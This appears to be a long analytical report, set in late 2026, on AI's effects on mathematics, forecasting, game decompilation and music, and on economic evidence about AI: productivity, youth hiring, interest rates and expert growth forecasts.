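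On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how evenly prime numbers are spread. If each whole number x had a 1/ln(x) chance of being prime, one would expect about 78,630 primes below a million. The actual count is 78,498. The hypothesis implies that the gap between the expected and actual counts never grows much faster than the square root of the number one counts up to.

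In mathematics, six months passed between the first historically significant AI proof and the solution of the field's most famous problem, the Riemann Hypothesis. Even the last step came with some warning, because AI had proved a weaker version of the hypothesis by October. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026), Aaronson recalls being asked at a dinner, the night before Alpöge's announcement, whether an AI proof was still several years away. He answered that one shouldn't be sure of such things any more.

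Both sides of the takeoff debate can find support here. As Christiano would expect, mathematicians first had about a year of weaker versions that were worth using. But a mathematician who ignored the test scores and waited for AI to prove something important would have seen no change until May and nearly all of it by November.

### Checking a proof nobody can read

Alpöge published his proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks that is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. The outline that came with it made no sense to specialists. Volunteers still certified the proof within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives their four criteria:

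1. The hypothesis itself must be stated correctly. Experts had already vetted the statement in Lean's standard library of mathematics.
2. The code must compile. Dozens of people ran it and got the same output file.
3. The code must prove that statement and not a subtly different one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. Every step must be valid. Several checking programs, written by different people in different languages, went through the exported proof.

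Only the first criterion requires mathematical judgment, and people had met it before the proof existed. These volunteers did not have to understand the argument, as referees for a mathematics journal would have. According to Aaronson, no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed retracting by then, though several without one had.

### How mathematicians experienced it

For many researchers, the change felt real when AI reached a problem they had worked on themselves. Earlier results had not much distressed the computer scientist Henry Yuen, but OpenAI's August batch included a quantum computing question he had spent a couple of years on as a graduate student. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) writes that this result "hits home" in a way the others had not. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three researchers hurried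 to publish a milestone result of their own before the October release, after hearing rumours of an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture.

Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist married to Aaronson, had worked towards that proof for as long as he had known her. In text messages he published in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), she called the central construction "some alien craziness" and said the paper was impossible to read without AI help. She also imagined a "heavenly" future for people with creative ideas that AI could check and carry out.

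Twenty-five Fields medallists published a joint protest on 11 September, a week after AI solved another major open problem. In the statement, posted on Tao's blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), they accept that AI can solve major problems in many fields but argue that a solution is only a proxy for understanding. Work on a famous problem used to yield new methods, which people discussed and simplified until they fitted into a textbook, and students learned by solving smaller problems along the way. The medallists fear that a flood of true-or-false answers could destroy this process, and that hurried announcements fail to credit earlier work.

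More than 7,000 people signed "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics" within a week. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that the objections "will not age well". He points out that mathematicians already rely on human proofs thousands of pages long, which no individual can fully absorb, and argues that groups of people could interpret AI's proofs in the same way. He may be right about any one proof, but OpenAI released 372 results in a day, and groups may not be able to keep up with that many.

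Working habits changed within months too. The share of math preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4 percent in April 2026 to 25 percent in August, according to Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, and to about half by late November, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Part of the increase may be greater openness, because thousands of mathematicians have signed a declaration since June that asks authors to disclose AI use. One of the declaration's writers says some authors still hide it, so actual use is probably well above half. AI's role can also be minor. In August, only 6 percent of preprints credited it with a substantial contribution to the research.

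### What reached everyone else

So far, these proofs have changed hardly anything outside mathematics. Aaronson notes that the weaker October theorem already had most of the consequences for number theory that a full proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have. Another October result, a method of multiplying whole numbers, beats a barrier dating from the 1960s, but by a margin far too small to notice on any real computer. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes a new algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect all the points of a network. Three researchers published it in November and credited AI with the main ideas. The algorithm solved a problem open for decades, but the best earlier method was already almost as fast.

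Mathematics often takes decades to find a use, and people now have to understand the results before they can build on them. Aaronson expects it to take years to understand the Riemann hypothesis result. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Reading the proofs is now the bottleneck, though AI may speed that up too. When Moshkovitz could not find clear statements of what one part of the Unique Games proof established, she asked GPT-6 Astra, which pieced them together from across the paper.

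A person's home life can stay much the same while AI transforms their profession. A couple of days before the Riemann announcement, Aaronson's wife told him that water was still leaking somewhere in the house. He replied that many of the smartest people he knew expected the world as we know it to end within 12 to 18 months, and she said they should still fix the leak.

### How often AI fails at mathematics

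The famous proofs make AI seem more reliable than it is. Adamczewski and Bloom point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that companies announce their successes but not their failures, so outsiders don't know how many problems the companies tried or what the attempts cost. The two researchers therefore chose 68 unsolved problems in advance, gave five AI models $300 to spend on each, and required a proof or disproof in Lean.

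| Test in autumn 2026 | Problems | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath's hardest tier | 43 with a known answer that a computer can check | 97.6 percent |
| First Proof | 10 from current research, each with a known proof of at most 12 pages | 9 of 10 |
| FrontierMath Erdős | 68 that nobody had solved | 2 of 68 |

GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. The problems were hard, picked from 652, and $300 may be far less than a company would spend on a famous theorem. But the result suggests that in September AI could not yet solve a given open problem on demand.

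In the table's second test, First Proof (2026), thirty experts graded the answers without knowing which system had written them. The winner, a system built on GPT-6 Astra, cost $1,888 for all ten problems. Astra by itself solved seven for $36, whereas OpenAI's model in the previous round solved five for $117. *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) had reported on that earlier round only in June. Reviewers still found the writing generally weak and judged the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions.

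### Forecasting contests

Professional forecasters estimate the chances of events such as elections and wars. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best AI programs. In spring 2025 the professionals led by 20 points per question. A year later the gap had almost closed, and on questions from May to August 2026 it was 0.26 points. Ben Wilson calls this a statistical tie in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September. The contest is open to both people and AI systems, and no AI had won it before.

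The published results showed the professional forecasters' lead over the bots shrinking. The bots have now matched the professionals in the team comparison but have not moved clearly ahead, whereas chess and Go programs went on to far surpass people. Some events are close to unpredictable, so both teams may be near the limit of what anyone can foresee. If so, the tie is weak evidence of how far AI could surpass people at work with more room for improvement.

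Few people outside forecasting contests have had reason to notice this change. A better forecast has an effect only when a decision-maker trusts it enough to act on it, and winning a contest doesn't by itself lead decision-makers to consult a bot.

### Rebuilding video games

Programmers write a game in readable source code, which a compiler turns into instructions for the machine. Companies normally sell only the instructions, so some hobbyists work backwards from them to recover usable source code, for example to make a game run on newer computers. This used to take a team of volunteers years for one game. By October 2026, hobbyists were using AI for such work, according to 404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (2026).

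Decompilation suits AI because a computer can compare the rebuilt program with the original, as TechSpot explains in *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026). An AI can therefore keep making changes and running the comparison without a person checking its progress.

On 15 October the hobbyists' site decomp.dev announced that it was closing and said that AI had broken the community side of the work. The games were getting easier to rebuild, but many volunteers, like the medallists, were apparently only partly motivated by the finished product.

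This case has had wider effects outside its field than the proofs have. AI has also written mostly functional clones of Adobe and Microsoft Office products, though their status under copyright law is unclear. If courts allow such copies, software companies could lose some of the protection they get from keeping source code secret; if not, most firms will keep paying for the originals.

### Recorded music

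The streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days, but these tracks make up only 1 to 3 percent of streams. In *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026), Deezer adds that up to 85 percent of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, meaning that people faked listening to collect royalties. If that rate still holds, genuine listening to AI tracks would be as little as 0.15 to 0.45 percent of all streams.

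These figures don't prove that listeners dislike AI music. Deezer labels the tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, so most subscribers never come across them. New uploads also compete with decades of existing recordings, so any day's uploads would get a small share of listening even if people had made them all. Still, a subscriber might not have noticed any change, even though somebody who saw only the upload figures would think AI had taken over half of music.

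### What the quick cases share

| Field | How fast it changed | Earlier signs | Effect on insiders | Effect on others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 14 months from 5 to 97.6 percent on a research-level test | Rising scores, useful help from AI, a partial Riemann proof | Lost problems, a joint protest, new working habits | Very little so far |
| Forecasting | About a year from a 20-point deficit to a tie | Published contest results | AI took the top two places in an open contest | Little, unless people act on the forecasts |
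| Game rebuilding | Years of work per game became quick by October 2026 | Steady gains in AI programming | A community site closed | Clones of office software |
| Music | AI passed half of uploads on peak days | Rising numbers of AI tracks | A flood of uploads, many linked to fraud | Little change in listening |

In the three cases where change came quickly, people can score the results with little dispute, the work needs no laboratory or building site, and the AI needs no license. AI improves fastest where a computer can check its answers, as the capability tests also showed, but the check needn't be immediate. A forecast about August can't be scored until August, though developers can test their bots on old questions in the meantime.

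Music, like mathematics, needs no physical steps, and almost anyone can upload a track. But no test settles whether a song is good, and each listener has to choose it separately. In mathematics, one correct proof settles a question for everybody, so a company can fail a thousand times and publish the attempt that passes, whereas a hospital can't treat a thousand patients and keep only the best result. AI that succeeds only occasionally can therefore transform mathematics while remaining useless for most jobs.

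Much of programming resembles the quick cases, since tests can catch many errors and a bad attempt does little harm. Drug development resembles them only until the trials begin. Law has few physical steps but many gatekeepers, and care work has many physical steps as well as many gatekeepers. AI research falls in between, because it is digital but depends on expensive experiments and on judgments that are slow to check. It is therefore plausible that parts of AI research will change as fast as mathematics did, but less plausible that the whole field will.

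Anthropic released a proof of an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem on 23 November, and OpenAI released its own later the same day. Aaronson thought the techniques looked similar. OpenAI may have had its proof ready and published it in response, but either way the two companies had reached the result at nearly the same time. That fits Christiano's picture of close competition better than Yudkowsky's of an odd prototype far ahead of everyone else.

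All of these examples suffer from a selection effect, because they come from fields that people already knew had changed. If AI overturned one field in fifty each year, someone could still compile a striking list. This weakens the evidence from mathematics least. Epoch launched its tests when AI could solve very few of their problems, and Aaronson recalls in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026) that sceptics twenty years ago named AI solving major mathematical problems as one of the signs that would alarm them. The Metaculus comparison also began while people were clearly ahead of AI. Game rebuilding is much weaker evidence, since few people outside the hobby would have named it in advance.

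## Output, jobs and interest rates so far

Government statistics cover the whole economy, so they avoid the selection effect of looking only at fields AI is known to have changed. In a visible run-up, investment in chips and data centres would probably rise first. Output per hour would then grow faster than its long-run average for several years. In occupations where AI can do much of the work, firms would produce more while hiring fewer people. Economic growth would rise last, reaching perhaps 5 to 10 percent a year about five years before the peak. Long-term interest rates could move before any of this, because they depend on what investors expect.

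### A strong quarter in an ordinary year

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent from July to September 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Output rose by just over 1 percent during the quarter, which would amount to 4.3 percent if that pace lasted a year. Quarterly rates vary a lot. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) shows a rate of 4 percent in the spring of 2025 and 0.2 percent at the end of that year.

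Longer periods look much calmer. The table uses the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), which covers businesses other than farms.

| American businesses | Latest figure | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Output, past year | +2.6% | +2.7% a year since late 2019 |
| Hours worked, past year | +0.2% | +0.4% a year since late 2019 |
| Output per hour, past year | +2.4% | +2.2% a year since 1947 |
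| Output per hour, yearly since late 2019 | +2.3% | +1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019 |
| Workers' share of output | 52.7% | Lowest since records began in 1947 |

Productivity growth has recovered from the weak 2010s, but only to its post-war average. The bureau's first estimate of the past year's gain was 2.1 percent, slightly below that average.

Productivity, profits and workers' share of output look less ordinary. Output per hour at corporations outside finance rose 5 percent in a year, and their profit per unit of output rose almost 19 percent. Workers' share of output has fallen to a record low, as one would expect if software were replacing labour. But one year is a short time for any of these measures, and manufacturing productivity fell slightly over the same period.

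### Building AI and using it

The national accounts don't measure AI's contribution separately. The clearest sign of it is in investment. *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026) gives annual growth rates from the first estimate of 37.4 percent for investment in information processing equipment, 9.6 percent for software and 7.5 percent for research and development. Brown attributes the later upward revision partly to stronger investment in AI infrastructure and software.

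Much of that spending adds less to American output than it seems to. Suppose a company spends $100 million on imported chips and $50 million on American builders to construct a data centre for them. Investment rises by $150 million, but statisticians subtract the imports, so GDP rises by only $50 million. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that imports of AI-related goods surged in the same quarter. Rainey also says data centres displaced home building, which fell at a 3.3 percent rate, though Wiseman attributes the decline to high mortgage rates.

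Consumer spending contributed more. It is about two-thirds of the economy and grew at a 3.8 percent rate, which accounts for roughly 2.5 of the 3.4 percentage points of growth in the first estimate.

According to the Harvard surveys, AI saves about 2.1 percent of working time. If people produced as much in each saved hour as in an average hour, output per hour would be about 2 percent higher than without AI. Spread over the time since ChatGPT's release, that is a little over half a percentage point a year. This would be a respectable contribution, but ordinary variation in productivity growth could easily hide it. The true figure is probably smaller, because some people use the saved time to rest or do less valuable work.

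French firms describe a similar stage. Genre and Parpais surveyed about 7,000 of them for the Banque de France early in 2026. Two-thirds of those with at least 20 employees used generative AI, mainly in support functions such as administration. Productivity gains had been limited so far. The firms expected larger gains within three years, along with a moderate fall in employment.

Programming, a small part of the economy, already shows the pattern one would expect in a run-up to transformative AI. France's statistics office, Insee (2026), found that programming firms' output had been rising in both France and the United States, while their employment had begun to fall over the previous two years, mostly among new entrants.

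### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed American evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could help with or do.

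Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI fell about 11 percent between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. In the other three groups it grew about 10 percent. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19 percent lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with the rest. The gap was 15 percent a year earlier. Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose about 6 percent.

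Employment of young people fell mostly because firms hired fewer of them, rather than because more left. Departures fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed. The drop in employment was concentrated in occupations where people use Claude to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where people mainly use it to help with their own work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. They tested several other explanations by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth.

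| What the comparison allows for | Gap at ages 22 to 25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
| Working from home | 15 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 points |
| All of these | 8 points |

Higher interest rates explain almost none of the gap, but remote work explains some of it. In *Is it AI or is it remote work that’s spiking youth unemployment?*, Dobson (2026) reports on research suggesting that firms have less reason to hire beginners when staff work from home. Beginners presumably learn less from colleagues they rarely meet.

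Education is the more serious problem. Exposed jobs tend to need degrees, so the gap could partly reflect a weak market for graduates that has nothing to do with AI. But AI may be why that market is weak, in which case adjusting for education also removes part of AI's effect. After all three adjustments, the remaining 8-point gap is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data, which overrepresent large firms and exposed occupations.

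### Why Europe and Canada disagree

French employers have changed their hiring in a similar way. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 study for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, combined administrative hiring records with a survey of firms' AI use. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, the researchers used a language model to rate how well AI could do the tasks in each occupation, taking into account the need for physical presence and human contact.

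Between November 2022 and March 2026, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell 28 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI and 7.5 percent in the least exposed. That amounts to about 75,000 fewer hires a year in the exposed jobs. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent* (2026) adds that the gap shrinks with age, which fits the American pattern.

Yet fewer people also left those jobs, with 23 percent fewer permanent contracts ending in the most exposed occupations. If an employer used to hire 100 young people a year and lose 100, it would now hire 72 and lose 77, so its young staff would shrink by only five a year. Total employment at firms that used AI heavily was not clearly different from employment elsewhere. Graduates might therefore find it much harder to get a first job even if people already employed at those firms see little change.

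The results from Scandinavia conflict. Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) reports on a Swedish study in which employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in jobs exposed to AI fell 6.5 percent relative to less exposed jobs at the same employer. Comparing jobs within one employer removes the effect of some firms doing badly overall. But Norwegian researchers who used three methods found no evidence that AI had hit young workers especially hard, according to Norwegian SciTech News (2026). Such an effect should have been easy to see in Norway, where 35 percent of workers used generative AI at work in 2025, the highest share in Europe.

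Statistics Canada's study also found little evidence that AI was to blame for the fall in youth hiring, as CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) reports. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026) adds that hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. Something else must explain at least that part of the fall. Canada's labour market as a whole was improving by the autumn. The unemployment rate fell 0.3 points to 6.4 percent in November, according to Statistics Canada's *Labour Force Survey, November 2026* (2026).

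The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. The French figure counts new permanent contracts, which can fall by a quarter without much change in the number of people employed. The American and Swedish figures count people in jobs. National conditions also differ, and a firm that has stopped expanding will hire fewer beginners whether or not it uses AI. I think the studies together make it likely that AI has reduced hiring of beginners in some occupations, most clearly in the United States, but they don't establish by how much.

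### Missing office jobs and shrinking call centres

The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimate a much larger American shortfall of 1.5 million white-collar jobs relative to the pre-pandemic trend, according to Axios' *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. As in the payroll data, the gap comes from people firms never hired. The two organisations name AI as a possible cause.

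The estimate of 1.5 million depends on how one extends the old trend. Technology firms hired heavily in 2021, and interest rates rose sharply the following year, so white-collar hiring would probably have slowed even without AI. The timing also makes AI a less likely cause, because the decline started only five months after ChatGPT's release, when few firms had done more than try it.

A fall in white-collar jobs is also hard to reconcile with the ADP data, in which employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew about 4 percent. This may be partly because Brynjolfsson and colleagues' main sample includes only firms that survived throughout, which tend to grow faster than the economy. "White-collar" and "most exposed" also cover different sets of jobs.

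AI should displace call-centre workers early, since much of their work is scripted conversation. Revelio Labs (2026) found in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that worldwide call-centre employment was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries as AI chatbots spread. In the middle-income countries studied, half of the workers who moved on found other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay.

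That is a fall of about 2 percent a year, which many workers could experience as normal turnover. In the Philippines, however, call centres and related firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to the industry's own association, cited in *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (The Straits Times, 2026). Companies in rich countries may be automating some calls while sending others to cheaper countries.

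### What interest rates should do

All these figures describe the past. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish proposed using real interest rates to see what investors expect, first in a 2023 essay, *AGI and the EMH*, and then in a paper, *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. People have little reason to save for 2040 if they expect to be ten times richer by then, and even less if they expect to be dead. If enough people held either belief, they would save less and borrow more, so borrowers would have to offer higher interest to attract the remaining savings.

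The relevant rate is the real interest rate, which is what a saver earns after inflation. In a simple version of the argument:

real rate = impatience + growth + yearly risk of death

Impatience is the extra return people want just for waiting. Growth means expected growth in their own consumption, and the last term here means the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone. With impatience at 1 percent, the formula gives these rates:

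| What people expect | Growth | Yearly risk of death | Real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary life | 2% | 0% | 3% |
| Explosive growth | 10% | 0% | 11% |
| Ordinary growth under a serious threat | 2% | 8% | 11% |

The last two rows have the same interest rate, so nobody could tell from a high rate whether investors expected riches or extinction. Economists often multiply growth by a number that reflects how quickly extra money matters less to people as they get richer. If that number is above 1, explosive growth would raise rates even more.

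In 2025, ten-year inflation-protected American government bonds paid a real yield of around 2 percent. Brown mentions higher borrowing costs in 2026, but nothing close to a real yield of 11 percent. With inflation at its October rate of 3.8 percent, that would mean ordinary government bonds paying almost 15 percent, as they last did in the early 1980s. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded in 2023 that markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years.

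This is good evidence against a confident, widely held expectation of transformation, but weaker evidence against a moderate one. A bond's yield is roughly the average of the yearly interest rates people expect over its life. Suppose investors were sure that growth would jump to 10 percent in seven years, raising yearly rates from 3 percent to 11. A ten-year bond would then yield 5.4 percent, the average of seven years at 3 percent and three at 11. If investors saw only a one-in-four chance of that jump, the yield would rise from 3 percent to about 3.6. Inflation worries or government borrowing can move yields by that much in a few months.

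### How yields moved when new models came out

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined how American bond yields changed around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024, rather than the level of yields. If each release had made investors expect faster growth or a greater risk of extinction, long-term yields should have risen.

Long-term US bond yields fell on average around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024, and stayed lower for weeks. The falls were unlikely to be due to chance, and occurred in ordinary government bonds, inflation-protected bonds and corporate bonds. In the simple model that Andrews and Farboodi use, the falls imply that investors lowered their growth expectations or came to see extreme outcomes, such as extinction or enormous abundance, as less likely.

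Prices respond to surprises, so the release of an impressive model can still lower expectations if investors had anticipated a better one. The sample also covers only a few releases, all from before AI proved famous theorems or wrote most of the leading companies' code. Repeating the exercise for 2026 would be useful.

### Why bond prices could be wrong

Investors may be slow to react, as Yudkowsky pointed out they were with Covid. Their mistake would also be unusually hard to correct. Someone who expects extinction in ten years can bet on rising interest rates, but can't collect after everyone is dead. The bet pays only if other investors come to agree while there is still time to spend the money. The trader might lose money for years while waiting, and few funds would allow that.

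A bet on explosive growth has a milder version of the same problem, since it pays out when everyone is rich and needs the money less. The few investors who follow AI closely therefore have less reason to push yields to the level they think is right.

A different objection is that people decide how much to save based on their own expected income, not total output. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, total output is a third higher by 2030, but wages in cognitive work are lower than they would have been. An accountant who expected that future might save more in case she lost her job. If many people did so, real rates could stay low, or even fall, before explosive economic growth. Rates would still reflect fears of extinction, because people who expected it would have no reason to save more.

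Rising interest rates also would not prove that investors had changed their minds about AI. Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. Companies borrowing that much compete with other borrowers for the same savings, which can raise rates even if everyone expects AI to be no more than a profitable product.

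### Share prices and the AI boom

Stock investors have been more optimistic about AI. In its November 2026 Financial Stability Report, the Bank of England warned that share prices still looked "stretched" on some measures despite recent falls, and that they depended on AI delivering the expected profits. The Bank also called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", according to Reuters. Financing is circular when, for instance, a chip maker invests in an AI company that then uses the money to buy chips from it.

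Share prices are a better guide to expected profits than to expected transformation. High share prices are consistent with calm bond yields, because a company can earn enormous profits by taking business from competitors or replacing its own staff while the economy grows at 3 percent. And investors who expected a transformation that threatened property rights or human survival might pay less for shares, however capable they thought AI would become.

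A crash would also be a poor guide to what AI can do. Insee warned that a sharp correction would have a major effect on the American economy, though it cited the International Monetary Fund's view that the risk of a bubble was smaller than in the dot-com boom. If lenders lost confidence, companies would build fewer data centres, and growth and hiring would fall. Existing models would remain just as capable, though slower chip purchases could delay later ones.

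### What calm figures can rule out

The American economy showed no strong run-up to transformative AI by the autumn of 2026. Business output had grown 2.6 percent in a year, about half of Davidson's 5 percent warning level. AI had not caused mass unemployment either, which would have appeared in the payroll data by June. If AI has already transformed work, it has done so in a few occupations, and mostly for people trying to enter them.

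These figures can't rule out a run-up that starts in 2027, because even the extreme scenario by Korinek and colleagues looks ordinary until the end of that year. They are even less informative about a sudden break, which could begin inside a single company.

Official figures also arrive late. The Bureau of Economic Analysis published its first estimate for July to September at the end of October, then raised it by 0.9 percentage points on 25 November. That revision was larger than the yearly boost we would expect from everyone's use of AI. By then, more than three months had passed since the middle of the quarter, almost long enough for AI's time horizon to double at METR's latest rate.

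## Expert surveys and dated forecasts

Bond yields are only indirect evidence of what investors expect, so researchers also ask people for probabilities and dates. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, ran a four-month tournament for 169 people, about half of them experts and half "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on questions such as who will win an election. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) lists 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts, while Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reverses the two numbers.

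For one question, superforecasters and experts estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in at least one year before 2100. An economy growing that fast doubles in five years. The median initial forecast was 5 percent among superforecasters and 25 percent among experts.

The institute designed the tournament to help the two groups agree. Participants read one another's arguments and had an incentive to explain their own clearly. They could also win a reward by predicting the other group's answers, which should have required them to understand its best arguments. By the end, the median superforecaster had dropped to 2.5 percent while the median expert was still at 25 percent, widening the gap from fivefold to tenfold. The gap was smaller on a related question in a closing survey, where superforecasters gave transformative AI a 3.8 percent chance by 2070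 and experts gave it 16 percent, according to *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs*.

Participants may have had too little time for this question, because they had dozens to answer. The institute therefore recruited 22 people who disagreed about AI and had them spend 20 to 80 hours over two months on each other's arguments. They had to summarise the opposing case to the other side's satisfaction. Their forecasts still didn't converge. This is weaker evidence about experts in general, because people chosen for their disagreement may be unusually hard to persuade.

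### Are the arguments too weak?

In the Asterisk essay, a sceptic about explosive growth who took part in the magazine's 2023 debate thinks the arguments fail to change minds because they are weak. People start from beliefs based on a lifetime of experience, little of it about AI, and a weak argument shouldn't change those beliefs much. For example, a model that predicts explosive growth under some assumptions and ordinary growth under others gives neither side much reason to change its mind.

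Probability theory supports part of this. The table shows where two people end up if they see the same evidence and agree on how strong it is, but one starts with a probability of 5 percent and the other with 25 percent.

| How much likelier the evidence is if explosive growth is coming | Starts at 5% | Starts at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 5% | 25% |
| 2 times | 10% | 40% |
| 20 times | 51% | 87% |
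| 200 times | 91% | 99% |

The gap between them grows from 20 points to 36 before it shrinks. Two reasonable people could therefore exchange good arguments and end up further apart, and only overwhelming evidence would bring them together. But the tournament doesn't quite fit this pattern either, because the superforecasters roughly halved their odds while the experts didn't move. The two groups must have drawn different lessons from the exchange, and the superforecasters may have been responding mostly to one another.

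If debate failed because the arguments were weak, and people were otherwise open-minded, strong evidence about AI should change their minds. The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys the same people repeatedly, offers a partial test. In the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, panelists predicted how large AI's impact would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture.

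Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the answers that 264 people gave to a question about AI's impact in two surveys. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between the two groups roughly halved over nine months of AI progress. Most individuals changed their answers little, though, and a question about impact is vaguer than one about growth.

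Two other studies examine what the disagreement is about. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the reasoning of guests on a popular technology podcast. They compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about whether AI threatens human survival and found that the arguments contradicted each other in 82 percent of the pairs. The two sides mostly disagreed about what will happen and what causes what, such as how quickly AI will gain new abilities and whether people could recover from a failure, and rarely about present facts. The study covers only the reasons guests gave aloud, which may not be their actual reasons.

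*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that disagreement among people asked about the economy came mainly from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to it, and less from different beliefs about how fast AI would improve. This helps explain why two years of impressive models have not settled the argument over growth. Better models are evidence about the pace of AI progress, but only their use across the economy can test beliefs about their economic effects.

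Starting beliefs matter, but evidence can still bear on them. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) traces the gap between growth forecasts to three assumptions and argues that each already yields testable predictions. Evidence about AI capability may be arriving first, and evidence about economic output last.

### Growth forecasts that barely overlap

Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The economists gave a 14 percent chance to a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI can run a business as well as a competent chief executive and robots do nearly all household and factory work faster than people. They gave 47 percent to a "moderate" scenario, in which AI completes five-day coding tasks. The AI experts gave the two scenarios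 almost the same combined probability as the economists did.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the median economist expected growth of only 3.5 percent a year even in the rapid scenario, compared with 2.5 percent in the unconditional forecast. By 2050 that would make the American economy 25 percent larger than otherwise. The economists gave several reasons for not expecting faster growth, including slow adoption, ageing populations, trade wars, and the years it takes to build power plants and data centres. Some noted that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. They did expect large changes in work, with the share of adults working or looking for a job falling from 62.6 percent to 55 percent by 2050.

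The economists' 80 percent range for growth in 2050 was 1 to 7 percent, so even its top end was less than half the tournament's 15 percent threshold. Such low growth is hard to reconcile with the scenario, in which robots could build more robots and end the shortage of workers. Strong bottlenecks or weak demand could still hold growth to 3.5 percent, but some respondents may have started from the growth rate they were used to and adjusted it too little.

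Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, collected published estimates and found the same division. Asterisk reports that almost all the economists in his chart expect AI to add less than 3 percentage points to annual growth, while AI insiders expect much more, in some cases about 30. His earliest entries include 2023 estimates of 1.5 extra points from Goldman Sachs and 2.8 from Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek. After ten years, an extra 1.5 points a year would make an economy about 16 percent larger than it would otherwise have been, and an extra 30 points would make it about 13 times as large.

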